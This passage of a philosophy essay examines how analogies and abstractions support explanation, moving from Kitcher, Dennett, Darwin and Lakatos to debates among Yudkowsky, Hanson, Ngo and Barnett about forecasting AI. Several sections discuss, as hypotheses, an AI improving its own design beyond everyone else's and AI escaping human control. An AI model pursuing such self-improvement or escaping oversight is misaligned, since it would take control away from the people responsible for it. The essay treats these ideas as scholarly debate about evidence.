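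Franklin-Hall (2016) raises another worry in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*. On early versions of the theory, psychologists and economists can give genuine explanations, but it seems these could never be better than physical ones, because a fuller physical description answers more what-if questions. Yet if someone wants to know why a bank collapsed, it is more helpful to say that its depositors panicked than to describe how each of their molecules moved.

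### Many facts from few patterns

Kitcher thinks scientists explain by unifying. On his view, the best explanations belong to the set of arguments that derives the most conclusions from the fewest argument patterns. A pattern is an argument with blanks in it, plus instructions for filling them and rules about which steps follow from which.

Genetics has a simple example of an explanatory theory. Suppose two parents each carry one copy of gene variant A and one of variant a, and each passes on either with probability ½. A quarter of their offspring should then be AA, half Aa and a quarter aa. If A is dominant, three-quarters will show its trait. The same pattern holds for both the colour and the shape of peas, and biologists later refined it to cover traits that depend on several genes.

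The instructions matter because they limit what can go in the blanks. Kitcher calls a pattern stringent if its conditions are hard to satisfy, and he warns that if we relax them all, any argument will fit. For example, the pattern "God wanted it to be the case that __; whatever God wants is the case; therefore __" yields every fact, but only because anything can go in the blanks. If we just counted how many facts are derived from how few patterns, it would rank above all of physics.

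Unification has a well-known problem with the direction of explanation. If the Sun is 45° above the horizon, a 10-metre tower casts a 10-metre shadow, and we can calculate either length from the other. But the tower's height explains the shadow's length, not the reverse. Kitcher replies that our sense of what depends on what comes from the patterns of argument that best organise our beliefs as a whole, and that these patterns don't include arguments from shadows to heights. Barnes, in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, considers the difficulty fatal. Woodward's test deals with it more directly. Building the tower higher lengthens the shadow, but waiting until evening for a longer shadow doesn't change the tower's height.

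### Prediction without a mechanism

If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that he will duck. You assume that he sees the brick, believes it will hurt and doesn't want to be hurt. To predict the ducking from physics, you would have to follow the light from the brick to his eye and the signals through his brain to his muscles, which nobody can do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires the intentional stance. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, describes it as treating an organism, or even a thermostat, as rational and as having beliefs relevant to its goals. The article contrasts it with the design stance, in which we treat a thing as made to fulfil certain functions.

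In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is not a physical part of an object, and a ring's lies in the hole, but engineers use centres of gravity all the time. An abstraction can also be precise but useless, like Dennett's "lost sock centre", which he defines as the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost.

He proposes a test for when a pattern is real. Picture a grid of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones all the way through, except for a few printing errors. Sending the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, you can send the rule and then the positions of the nine, at about ten bits each, which is far shorter. A pattern exists in the data if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it. (Naming errors one by one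 soon stops paying. With ninety of them the positions alone take 900 bits, though a more efficient code would still save about half.)

More than one pattern can be real at once. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder on each bet. Both can get rich, and Jones might do better because he has time to place more bets.

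The same thing happens on a larger scale in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell's state depends on how many of its neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it was. If three are on, it will be on, and with any other number it will be off. Somebody could, in principle, build a chess-playing computer from perhaps ten trillion of these cells. You could predict what it will do by applying the rule to every cell for thousands of steps, or you could work out a good chess move and accept that your prediction will sometimes be wrong.

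By the five tests, the intentional stance is not clearly a theory or a mere picture. It does well on intervention, because it lets you predict that the man won't duck if you convince him the brick is foam. It also covers many situations with one pattern of reasoning. But it is rather easy to vary, because if he stands still we can always say that he wanted to be hit. It also doesn't specify any parts of the brain. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the brain has structures that correspond to them. Dennett replies that selection can produce an orderly result without any internal part that contains the rule, just as birds' wings conform to aerodynamics although the principles are not written down anywhere in the bird.

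Even a sympathetic critic thinks Dennett applies the stance too widely. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* grants a real analogy between a thermostat and a thinking animal, but would allow talk of beliefs and wants only where it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. "It switches the heating on when the temperature drops" already describes what a thermostat's episodes have in common, so "it wants the room to be warm" adds nothing.

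The difference between a lens and a theory is largely one of degree. Popper speaks of degrees of testability, Woodward of degrees of invariance, and Craver of a continuum from rough sketches to complete descriptions. But whether the parts an account describes exist is not a matter of degree. Adding detail to a slide rule's two logarithmic sticks would never make them an explanation of how people do arithmetic. An account can also do well on one test and badly on another, as Balmer's formula does, so it is more useful to ask which questions it can answer than to give it one overall mark. Looking at AI through the history of capitalism may teach someone something even if they name no mechanism. But if they conclude, as Land does, that humans cannot control the process, they need an account that rules control out.

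### From breeding to natural selection

Charles Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with breeders. Pigeon fanciers had produced fantails, pouters and other strange birds from what he argued was a single wild species. In each generation, they bred from the birds that had slightly more of the traits they wanted. As a lens on wild species, the comparison drew attention to small inherited differences, but it left open what selects among them in nature, where there is no breeder.

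Darwin argued for natural selection from facts about wild populations. More young are born than can survive, they differ from one another, and they tend to resemble their parents. Kitcher sets out the resulting argument as a pattern he calls Simple Selection. It starts with an ancestral population whose members varied in some trait. In their environment, one variant gave its owners more offspring, on average, than the others did. If the variants were heritable, no new ones arose, the environment stayed the same and enough generations passed, then all the descendants now have the successful variant.

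These premises don't include a breeder, and they can be used to make calculations. Suppose that offspring inherit a variant exactly and that its carriers leave 1% more offspring than the rest. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 1% each generation, and the variant spreads from one individual in a thousand to all but one in a thousand in about 1,400 generations.

Natural selection also rules out features of wild species that formed solely for the good of another species. Breeding would lead us to expect such features, since many sheep grow more wool than is good for them because people want it. Darwin wrote that proof of a single one in the wild would destroy his theory, because it could not have spread by helping its owners to reproduce.

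Later biologists could intervene. In the 1970s John Endler moved guppies from a stream in Trinidad with dangerous predators to one whose only predator was much less of a threat. Bright males are easier for predators to see but more attractive to females, so the theory predicted that the males would become more colourful, and within about two years they had.

Darwin's account still had a gap. "Heritable" was a filler term in Craver's sense, because nobody knew how inheritance worked and Darwin's own guess was wrong. Genetics eventually filled the gap, and Kitcher notes that biologists can now derive several of the premises that Darwin had to assume. But the decisive change had come earlier, when Darwin replaced the breeder's choice with a process that he and others could look for in the wild, so that the theory no longer depended on the analogy. Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural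 selection independently, argued in 1858 that domestic animals are a poor guide to wild ones.

### Electricity as a fluid

In the mid-eighteenth century, Benjamin Franklin treated electricity as a fluid present in all bodies. A body with more than its normal share was positive, and one with less was negative. Rubbing glass with silk moved fluid from the silk to the glass, so the glass gained what the silk lost. The idea was productive, and physicists still hold that the total charge stays constant.

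The details of the one-fluid theory of electricity were easy to vary. The theory described negative bodies as short of fluid, which didn't readily explain why two of them repel each other. In 1759 Franz Aepinus added the assumption that particles of ordinary matter repel each other. Other physicists preferred two fluids to one, and no experiment of the time could distinguish between the two theories.

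Teachers now use a version with water, in which the battery is a pump, the voltage is pressure, the current is the rate of flow and a thin wire is a narrow pipe. It correctly suggests that the current is the same all the way round a simple loop. But it also suggests that current would pour out of a cut wire, as water does from a cut pipe, when in fact the current stops. Doubling a pipe's width at the same pressure increases a smooth flow sixteenfold, but doubling a wire's width at the same voltage increases a steady current only fourfold. The water version also gives no reason to expect that a current deflects a compass needle.

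Physicists eventually found that electrons flow in a wire, but this supported the comparison of electricity to a fluid much less than Darwin's work supported the comparison of natural selection to breeding. Inherited differences in reproduction change both pigeon breeds and wild species, so Darwin could apply the same central process to nature without a breeder. Pressure pushes water through a pipe, while an electric field drives electrons through a wire. Physicists had to learn about the field from experiments on electricity, and once they had, the comparison with water explained nothing further.

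Picturing electric current as water flowing through pipes helps a student who wonders why a bulb dims when she adds another in series. A lens should direct attention to something that matters, as this one does to resistance, and raise questions that people can investigate, as the comparison with selective breeding did for Darwin. The person who offers it should also say where it stops applying. For example, current does not spill out of a cut wire the way water spills out of a cut pipe.

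## The dispute over deep causes in arguments about AI

Darwin could stop relying on the comparison with pigeon breeding once he had facts about wild populations. People who forecast AI rarely have comparable facts, because they are predicting systems that nobody has built yet. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about what anyone can infer without such facts. Yudkowsky held that a similarity between two things supports a prediction only if the same causes operate in both. Hanson thought that Yudkowsky's "deep" causes were one of many useful sets of abstractions.

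### Solder and abacus beads

Yudkowsky pointed out that a chip's ability to add doesn't come from the slight resemblance between the drops of solder on its circuit board and the beads on an abacus. The chip's designers understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, and their proof would hold even if nobody had ever made an abacus. The Wright brothers watched birds, but likewise didn't refer to them when calculating that their aircraft would fly.

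Yudkowsky's main target was an argument about neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Some people expected such a network to become intelligent because, like the brain, it was complicated and did many things in parallel. Yudkowsky replied that earthworms have neurons too. An engineer whose chip gives 2 + 2 = 5 can look for the faulty step, but someone whose brain-like network turns out to be stupid has no such step to find. He therefore proposed a test in which the builder must explain, without mentioning brains, how the program will produce intelligence. He thought nobody who failed this test would succeed in designing AI.

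That last claim has held up poorly. Large language models are neural networks, and their developers could not have explained beforehand why training a network to predict text would enable it to write computer programs. His point about inference has held up better. Researchers had been building brain-like networks for decades, and most of those networks could do very little, so their likeness to the brain was poor evidence that any particular one would work. The likeness was a better reason to keep trying, and Bartha requires no more than that of a plausible analogy.

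Yudkowsky accepted some inferences from similarity. If you crossed a river on a fallen log yesterday, another log will probably do today. People also predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they ask when they finished last year than if they imagine each trip. Psychologists call a forecast based on similar past cases the outside view, and one based on the details of the case the inside view. Yudkowsky thought the outside view works for shopping because much the same causes operate every December.

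### Hanson's hammer

In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), Hanson replied that no feature is deep or shallow in itself. An abstraction keeps some details and drops the rest, and whether it is good depends on the question. To work out how hard a hammer hits, we need its length, the mass of its head and the share of energy it loses in recoil. A half-kilogram head moving at 8 metres per second carries 16 joules, whatever its colour. But someone who wants to hang the hammer on a wall should care about its colour and texture. He can learn a good deal about how the hammer will look from a mask with a similar colour and texture, but nothing about how hard the hammer is to carry.

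The same thing happens with language models. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak discusses the nickname "stochastic parrot", which suggests that a model merely stitches together likely sequences of words. He compares two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. The smaller, with 13 billion adjustable numbers, guesses the next word-fragment with a probability of roughly 14%, and the larger, with 175 billion, with a probability of 17.7%. As parrots, they are nearly equal. But the smaller gets 9.2% of three-digit subtractions right and the larger 94.2%. Someone who thinks of both as parrots would be about right on how well they predict text and badly wrong on whether they can subtract. (The jump is less dramatic digit by digit. If a model gets each of three digits right independently, 45% per digit gives about 9% of whole answers and 98% gives about 94%.)

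Hanson's reply leaves a difficulty, because we have no knowledge of future AI comparable to the physics that tells us which features of a hammer matter for its blow. That physics is the kind of causal knowledge Yudkowsky wanted. In "Whence Your Abstractions?", which follows the hammer essay in the published collection of the debate, Yudkowsky rightly asked where Hanson's abstractions came from. Hanson answered that they came from academic research on innovation and economic growth, and so had already proved useful in other cases. He told Yudkowsky he couldn't see how anyone could be confident in abstractions unconnected to the historical record or other data.

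### What past growth implies

Hanson thought the arrival of machine minds was relevantly similar to the arrival of humans, farming and industry. In other work he has estimated that the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years while people foraged, about every thousand years once they farmed, and about every fifteen years in the industrial era. Growth sped up by a factor of about 250 the first time and about 67 the second. If machine minds bring a third speed-up within that range, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. Hanson also expected growth to involve much of the economy, since innovations had usually spread through trade and copying. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought a single AI might improve its own design, become better at improving it, and leave everyone else behind.

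Yudkowsky objected to extending a trend past a change in what produces it. One such trend is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2008 he accepted extending it to 2015, because human engineers would still be designing the chips, but he objected to extending it past the point where AI systems do the engineering.

Suppose a doubling takes 24 months, of which engineers spend 18 thinking and 6 waiting for factories. If equally skilled AI engineers think ten times as fast, the next doubling takes 1.8 + 6, or 7.8 months. If the engineers had spent all 24 months thinking, it would take 2.4. Someone who knows that engineers' thinking drives the trend can predict that it will speed up, but must also know about the factories to predict by how much. Yudkowsky claimed no more for his own method, which he thought could sometimes show that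 things should go faster, but not that a doubling time should fall by half.

He later compared the problem to one in economics. While the US central bank was trying to keep inflation moderate, economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When the bank let prices rise faster to bring unemployment down, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the old relation shifted. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas concluded that such a relation was not fundamental enough to guide a change of policy. In Woodward's terms, it was not invariant under the intervention policymakers wanted to make.

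Hanson has a partial answer, because his series already includes two changes of cause. Farmers grew richer by different means than foragers did, and the economy still sped up. But two speed-ups are too few to support much generalisation, the figures for prehistory are rough, and human brains produced the innovations in every period. If machines take over innovation, they change something that stayed constant throughout his record. Against Yudkowsky, a commenter on one of his essays worried that reasoning from the details of a case invites bias, and that readers would copy his method with less success.

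### Ngo asks for predictions

By 2021, developers had built much more capable AI systems by a route that neither man had made central in 2008. They had trained neural networks with more computing power, without any AI redesigning itself. In a written conversation that year, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what this meant for Yudkowsky's older arguments. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction, self-improvement, and had given too little weight to how messy such abstractions become in the real world.

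Yudkowsky did not think messiness was the problem. What he had believed about self-improvement could still be true, but something else had happened first. He compared his mistake to worrying about how an app will handle a million users when the company is about to fail because it can't hire enough programmers to write it. Ngo replied that a forecast also relies on a usually unstated assumption that nothing else will make the abstraction less relevant. If that assumption fails, a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes an incorrect argument. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people should learn to state the assumption. This was a substantial concession, because even a true principle about self-improvement would not show that self-improvement determines what happens.

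They disagreed more about "consequentialism", by which Yudkowsky means choosing actions for the outcomes they lead to. He thinks an AI able to do extremely difficult things in the world will have to plan this way, and that such planning is dangerous if it aims at the wrong outcome. In the formal version, expected utility theory, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action and picks the action with the highest total. It would choose a 50% chance of 10 units of value over a certain 4, because the gamble has an expected value of 5.

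One argument for the theory is that people who violate it can lose money and gain nothing. Suppose that someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny each time to swap a drink for one he prefers. Starting with juice, he pays to swap it for coffee, then for tea, then for juice again. He ends up with the drink he started with and three pennies fewer. Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo work through dozens of such cases to understand the concept properly.

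Ngo instead asked what the theory had predicted, for instance in economics. Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because natural selection had shaped human minds for a very different life and people had still planned their way to the Moon. But he was interpreting a success that was already known. Ngo wanted something that people had learned from the theory before they found it out in another way.

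Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in the last conversation of the series, between Shah and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky objected that Ngo was holding probability theory to the standards of Newton's theory of gravity. Astronomers could use gravity to predict Neptune, but Yudkowsky thought it made no sense to ask for a planet that probability theory discovered. He said we should ask how we know that a real system is close to the abstraction. Ngo answered that he first had to know whether the abstraction made sense at all. If the investor George Soros tells him that some event follows from Soros's theory of "reflexivity", Ngo can't tell whether it does, because the theory isn't defined well enough. An advance prediction would help him distinguish "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors".

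Ngo's request was reasonable for someone in his position. Yudkowsky may have had good grounds that he could not convey, but outsiders also meet people who are equally sure of bad theories. Yudkowsky himself complained about people who attribute every problem to capitalism without making definite predictions. Ngo used the same example against him, arguing that if outsiders had to accept a deep theory before seeing compelling evidence for it, they would also have to accept theories that link general-purpose AI to capitalism, symbolic logic or cultural evolution. He considered these links useful perspectives, but Yudkowsky needed something much more fundamental.

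In another conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had come close to predicting it in advance. Yudkowsky thus accepted that such predictions can support a view, and denied only that every sound principle has to gain its credibility this way.

### Deep and shallow knowledge

Soon after the exchange, Adam Shimi, who researches alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), went through Yudkowsky's writings to work out what he means by "deep". Shimi's first example is a restaurant where you have enjoyed the same dish twenty times. If that is all you know, your knowledge is shallow, and you can't tell whether a new cook or a new butcher would spoil the dish. If you know that the dish is good because of its seasoning, you can ignore the butcher and ask whether the new cook has the recipe.

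Shimi interprets deep knowledge as a very compact causal account of which kinds of hypothesis turn out to be right. People can use it to recover much of what they already know and to rule out large groups of new ideas, but it seldom picks out one exact answer. For example, a physicist can use the laws of thermodynamics to reject a perpetual motion machine without studying the drawings, but not to work out how fast next year's engines will be.

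Shimi first treated Albert Einstein's theory of gravitation as an example of deep knowledge, then decided it was the product of such knowledge. Einstein had learned from earlier physics what a law of nature tends to look like, which let him reject most possible theories of gravity before anyone tested his own. If we rule out every candidate but one, we have good reason to believe the one that is left.

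Good scientists do reason this way, but they can still be wrong. The physicists who inferred from sound and water waves that light must travel through an ether also relied on a compact causal principle that fitted every wave they understood. Einstein could also draw on many laws that physicists had already confirmed, whereas nobody has a set of superhuman AI systems to study for common features.

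### Checking a theory that mainly forbids

A theory can rule out a great deal, predict few exact values and still be easy to test. Thermodynamics limits the share of heat that an engine can turn into work to 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ is the temperature of the heat source and T₂ that of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 800 kelvin and a river at 300, the limit is 1 − 300/800, or 62.5%. If an inventor demonstrates an engine that reaches 70%, physicists will look for a hidden source of energy before they give up the theory. This is a fair response, because they may not find one. If other people built such engines and nobody found a hidden source, that would be strong evidence against thermodynamics.

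In the discussion that followed Ngo's exchange with Yudkowsky, one participant offered a prediction of the same kind from expected utility theory. Some bacteria can turn substance A into B and also B into A. Under the theory, a bacterium should not run both reactions at once if the round trip wastes energy. A biologist who found one that did should look for a benefit from the cycle. If there was none, the participant would count that heavily against the theory. Apparent waste often has a use. For example, brown fat in newborn babies burns fuel without storing the energy, and the heat keeps them warm.

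So a theory that rules out some outcomes can make checkable claims about living things. But a biologist who had never heard of expected utility would also expect natural selection to remove pointless waste, so confirming such claims would do little to support Yudkowsky's use of the theory. It would be even weaker evidence about whether developers will get dangerous planners when they train AI systems.

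It is also harder to recognise an exception to consequentialism than an engine that is too efficient. Ngo imagined an agent that turns down money out of a sense of honour. Yudkowsky allowed that honour might be a means to some goal. Ngo objected that people often don't think of their principles this way, and gave the instinct not to kill as an example. Yudkowsky attributed this to people's poor insight into their own minds. He may be right, but this defence requires evidence of the goal that is independent of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Otherwise, a defender could invent a goal for any behaviour, and no behaviour could count against the theory.

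Yudkowsky does not claim that his views on AI are as certain as thermodynamics. He told Ngo that if he had that certainty, they would not be having the debate. His argument relies partly on a theorem that agents with circular preferences can lose money as the tea drinker does. It also relies on the empirical claim that training will produce AI systems that avoid such losses and plan over long periods.

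### Barnett's objection to analogies for AI risk

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett complained that people take analogies for AI risk as arguments, and often intend them that way. His examples include comparisons of AI with aliens, engineered viruses and a chimpanzee raised from infancy. The chimpanzee is charming when young, but as an adult it may tear off its keeper's face. Barnett accepts that this illustrates how a system *could* turn out badly despite a careful upbringing. He objects when people treat it as evidence of what is likely, because it suggests that the speaker has a worked-out model of AI when no such model exists.

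Barnett points out that a golden retriever also grows up among people, and comparing AI to one would leave the opposite impression. The chimpanzee comparison gives no reason to think that AI is more like a chimpanzee than a dog. He makes a similar complaint about the argument from evolution, which says that natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet many people now use contraception, so an AI might also end up with aims that its training did not reward. But the researcher Quintin Pope argued that people today grow up and learn in the modern world, which makes them more like a new training run than an old system in new surroundings. Someone who compares AI training with learning over a human lifetime may come to a different conclusion.

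Barnett wanted people to rely much less on analogies and argue in detail about AI itself. He also sketched the future he expected, in which AI systems are "born directly into our society", fill roles shaped for humans and befriend hundreds of millions of people. A critic replied that this wording makes readers think of children, and that an explicit analogy is easier to examine than one implied by word choice. Barnett answered that he had presented the passage as a picture, not an argument. David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, similarly objected that Barnett had called his picture a straightforward extrapolation of current trends without giving the model that would make it one.

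These replies show how hard it is to do without comparisons. They don't rescue the chimpanzee as evidence, which was Barnett's main point.

### Analogies that make one point

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, thinks the problem is how people use analogies rather than the analogies themselves. A physics textbook can compare an electromagnetic field to a shaking string, although the two differ in most respects. He thinks readers should ask what point the comparison is meant to make and whether the differences affect that point.

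One such point is that something is possible. If somebody claims that governments could not conceivably neglect the dangers of AI after an early disaster had made them obvious, Byrnes would point to how little the world has invested since COVID-19 in preventing the next pandemic. The claim is about what governments do after a warning, so one counterexample refutes it, even though a virus is not a computer program. Similarly, anyone who thinks that spreading knowledge is always good has to consider a recipe that lets anybody start a pandemic. But we can't infer from either example how often governments ignore warnings or how dangerous a particular AI model is.

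Byrnes also rejects weighing all the likenesses between two things against all the differences. He asks whether he and Manheim are more alike than different, a question that has no answer without a topic. They are almost the same in a conversation about the heart and blood vessels of animals, but may have little in common in one about favourite films. Mill's calculation with shared properties failed for much the same reason. Manheim replied that people do compare AI with biological risks carelessly, so a general warning is still useful. That claim is about readers' habits and is compatible with Byrnes's logic.

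Barak similarly recommends saying "This aspect of AI is like X" rather than "AI is like X". He applies this to a 2023 article in which Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi compared language models with markets, bureaucracies and democracies, all of which turn masses of information into something simpler. Barak finds the comparison interesting, but points out that people also use ChatGPT as a tutor and a programming assistant, and markets and bureaucracies don't resemble either. This counts against Farrell's remark that the models are nothing new, but not against a narrower claim about what gets lost when a system condenses information.

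### Where the parties still differ

All of these writers accept that a comparison can suggest something worth investigating, and none thinks it proves a conclusion by itself. Hanson and Yudkowsky also agree that the shared features must bear on the question. They disagree about what to do when nobody knows the causes well. Hanson would use the abstractions that have worked best on earlier cases, while Yudkowsky would reason from a rough causal model and accept that it yields only a few crude answers. Barnett asks for more explicit models than either kind of argument usually provides.

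Yudkowsky and Ngo also disagree about what to do when an expert can't explain the source of his confidence. Yudkowsky recommends working through enough examples to see the pattern. Ngo would accept a full explanation too, but asks for predictions when he can't get one. Yudkowsky also objects to people staying abstract. Someone who proposes an AI that "just helps humans" may imagine it designing molecular factories when asked how powerful it is, and giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. Describing the AI concretely would make them choose between the two. It is fair to ask for a concrete description of "consequentialism" too, because the word has to mean the same thing in a bacterium, a person and a trained network if evidence about one is to support conclusions about another.

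Ngo has since moved closer to Hanson on where to look for evidence. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he writes that the principles of agency are "scale-free", so economics, sociology and politics can improve work on alignment. Saying that a person, a company and an AI system share a structure governed by the same principles is a much stronger claim than saying that companies are a useful way to think about AI. By the standard he set for Yudkowsky, he would need to define those principles precisely enough to predict something about AI systems that people don't already know.

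## Counterexamples and noncentral cases

Steven Byrnes needed only one example, the world's neglect of pandemic prevention after COVID-19, because he was answering a claim about what governments could never do. A single counterexample refutes a universal claim, but it is much weaker evidence against a claim about a tendency or what is typical. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but most swans may still be white. Similarly, a smoker who lives to 95 doesn't refute the claim that smoking shortens lives. Lifelong smokers lose about ten years on average, and that average already includes the few who live to 95. Challenging the claim would require comparing many smokers with many otherwise similar non-smokers.

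People who compare AI with something older often don't say whether they are claiming a universal rule or a tendency. Suppose someone argues that AI will escape human control because self-amplifying processes do. A nuclear reactor contains such a process, since each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that can split others. Operators keep it steady with rods that absorb neutrons, so that each split leads on average to exactly one more. The reactor refutes the claim that all self-amplifying processes escape control, but not the claim that they tend to. Someone who answers the reactor example by falling back on the weaker claim can't then conclude that AI *will* escape. They would have to say how often such processes escape and why AI should be one of those that do.

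### Euler's formula and the picture frame

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) used a piece of geometry to study how people respond to counterexamples. He wrote the paper as a dialogue between a teacher and his pupils, with footnotes showing that real mathematicians had made many of the same arguments.

The class is discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. For a cube, V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that other solids, such as pyramids and prisms, also give 2. A natural guess was that every polyhedron does.

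The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. We imagine that the surface of the solid is thin rubber, cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. This leaves one face fewer, so we have to show that V − E + F is now 1. Next, we draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Then we remove the triangles one at a time, working inwards from the boundary. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one corner, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the total for the original solid must have been 2.

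But some solids don't give 2:

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| L-shaped block | 12 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Square picture frame with a joint at each corner | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Large cube with a small cube on top | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |

One pupil, Delta, responds to each counterexample by redefining "polyhedron". He says the hollow cube is really two polyhedra, one inside the other. To exclude the picture frame, he requires that through any point in space we can draw a plane that cuts the solid in a single polygon. A plane through the hole in the frame always cuts it in two polygons. The mathematician Ernest de Jonquières made this argument in 1890. Another pupil mockingly suggests that Delta define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. The formula would then have no exceptions,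 but we would learn nothing about solids from it. Land's definition of capital, which includes whatever reliably speeds up the circuit of commerce and industry, protects his thesis in much the same way.

A second pupil, Beta, accepts the counterexamples and restricts the claim. He first excludes solids with hollows or tunnels. After hearing about two pyramids joined along one edge, which give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, he restricts it further to convex solids, which have no dents. In Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, the teacher prefers this to Delta's method but objects that Beta may have given up too much. The L-shaped block, for example, has a dent and still gives 2. Beta also chose his restriction without asking where the proof goes wrong, so he can't say what convexity has to do with the formula.

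The teacher instead looks for the step that fails. If you remove a face from the picture frame, you can't stretch the rest flat without tearing it, because of the hole through the middle. Cauchy had assumed, apparently without noticing, that every polyhedron can be flattened this way. The teacher turns the assumption into a condition, so that the formula now covers only solids that can be stretched flat after losing a face. The L-shaped block qualifies, but so does the large cube with a small one on top, which gives 3. For this solid, the second step fails. The exposed top of the large cube is a ring around the small one, and a line from the ring's inner boundary to its outer boundary adds an edge without adding a face, because it doesn't cut the ring in two. The teacher therefore adds a second condition, that every diagonal must divide its face into two pieces.

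We learn something new about solids only from the repair. Delta's method adds nothing to what we know about picture frames, and Beta's gives us a list of shapes that seem safe. The repair identifies which feature of each solid causes the trouble, so we can work out what will happen in cases nobody has raised. A tunnel lowers the total by two, and a ring-shaped face raises it by one. Suppose a carpenter cuts the picture frame from a single board, so that it has no joints and its front and back are both rings. The total should be 2 − 2 + 1 + 1 = 2, and counting confirms this, since 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. This frame breaks both of the teacher's conditions but still satisfies the formula, so someone who checked only the total would have counted it as another success.

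### When a repair is genuine

A counterexample can also refute an argument without refuting its conclusion. In the first version of his proof, the teacher could remove the triangles in any order. A pupil pointed out that removing one from the middle takes away a face but no edges or corners, so the total changes. The pupil's example was a cube, which does satisfy the formula. Similarly, someone who shows that a chimpanzee is a poor model for AI has removed one argument that AI is dangerous, but has not shown that AI is safe.

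Repairing a theorem can turn into redefining its terms. A cylinder has three faces (two discs and the curved side), two circular edges and no corners, which makes 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. When a pupil raises it against the repaired theorem, the theorem's defender answers that he had tacitly required each face to have at least one diagonal. The others accuse him of doing what he had criticised in Delta. They agree that it is better to state the new assumption openly and check that the proof uses it. In this case it does, because without diagonals we can't divide the faces into triangles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* notes that something like the original claim often survives this process in an improved form.

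Claims about markets or machines rarely come with a proof to examine, but there may be a mechanism. A nuclear reactor, for example, is a counterexample to the claim that self-amplifying processes escape control. Asking why operators can control it is more useful than dismissing it as "not really" self-amplifying or listing it as an exception. Fewer than one in a hundred of the neutrons emerge late, with delays ranging from a fraction of a second to about a minute. Engineers design the reactor so that the reaction can't sustain itself without these late neutrons, which gives people and machinery time to move the control rods. The repaired claim is that self-amplifying processes escape control when they grow faster than anyone can respond. To apply it to AI, we would have to compare how fast AI systems improve or act with how fast people can intervene.

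Some counterexamples depend on how we describe the case. One star-shaped solid has 12 five-pointed faces that pass through one another, 30 edges and 12 corners, so corners minus edges plus faces equals −6. If we instead describe its surface as 60 triangles with 90 edges and 32 corners, the result is 2. Both counts are correct. We can similarly count a corporation as one agent or as thousands of people, but we shouldn't switch between the two to get the answer we want.

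### Arguing from the typical case

A noncentral case is a member of a category that lacks features its typical members have. The picture frame is one, and people who hadn't thought of it drew a false conclusion about the whole category. People can also err in the other direction, by putting a noncentral case in its category and then judging it as if it had the features it lacks. The blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, named this the noncentral fallacy.

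In Alexander's main example, someone opposes a statue of Martin Luther King because King was a criminal. King knowingly broke the law by taking part in an illegal protest against segregation. But we dislike criminals mostly because the typical criminal hurts other people for his own gain, and King did not. The same trick works with approving words. One of Alexander's readers suggested the example "abortion is a medical procedure", which is true but leaves out everything the two sides disagree about.

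It isn't enough to reply that King is a noncentral criminal, because his opponent may think that anyone who knowingly breaks the law weakens respect for it, whatever his motives. This argument applies to King as much as to a burglar, so his defenders have to answer it. *Revisiting Non-centrality*, a reply to Alexander, objects that people disagree about which cases are central, and that the word "fallacy" tends to end a conversation. It recommends listing the similarities and differences instead. King broke the law, as thieves do, but he was non-violent, arguably unselfish and arguably challenging an unjust law. The two sides can then argue about which of these matters.

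Sometimes the category itself justifies the conclusion. The US constitution protects free speech, and in 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that this covers burning the flag as a protest. Flag burning is an unusual kind of speech, but the rule applies to the whole category. Another of Alexander's readers thought this could be true of moral categories. Someone who believes that murder is wrong because it is murder, and not because of the harm it does, makes no mistake in condemning an unusual murder. A third reader replied that it would be strange if such judgments had nothing to do with harm and yet nearly always applied to harmful acts.

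No law of nature applies to everything we call a "technology" or an "agent", so anyone who predicts what AI will do from such a category has to name the feature that would cause the predicted behavior. Bartha requires the same of analogies.

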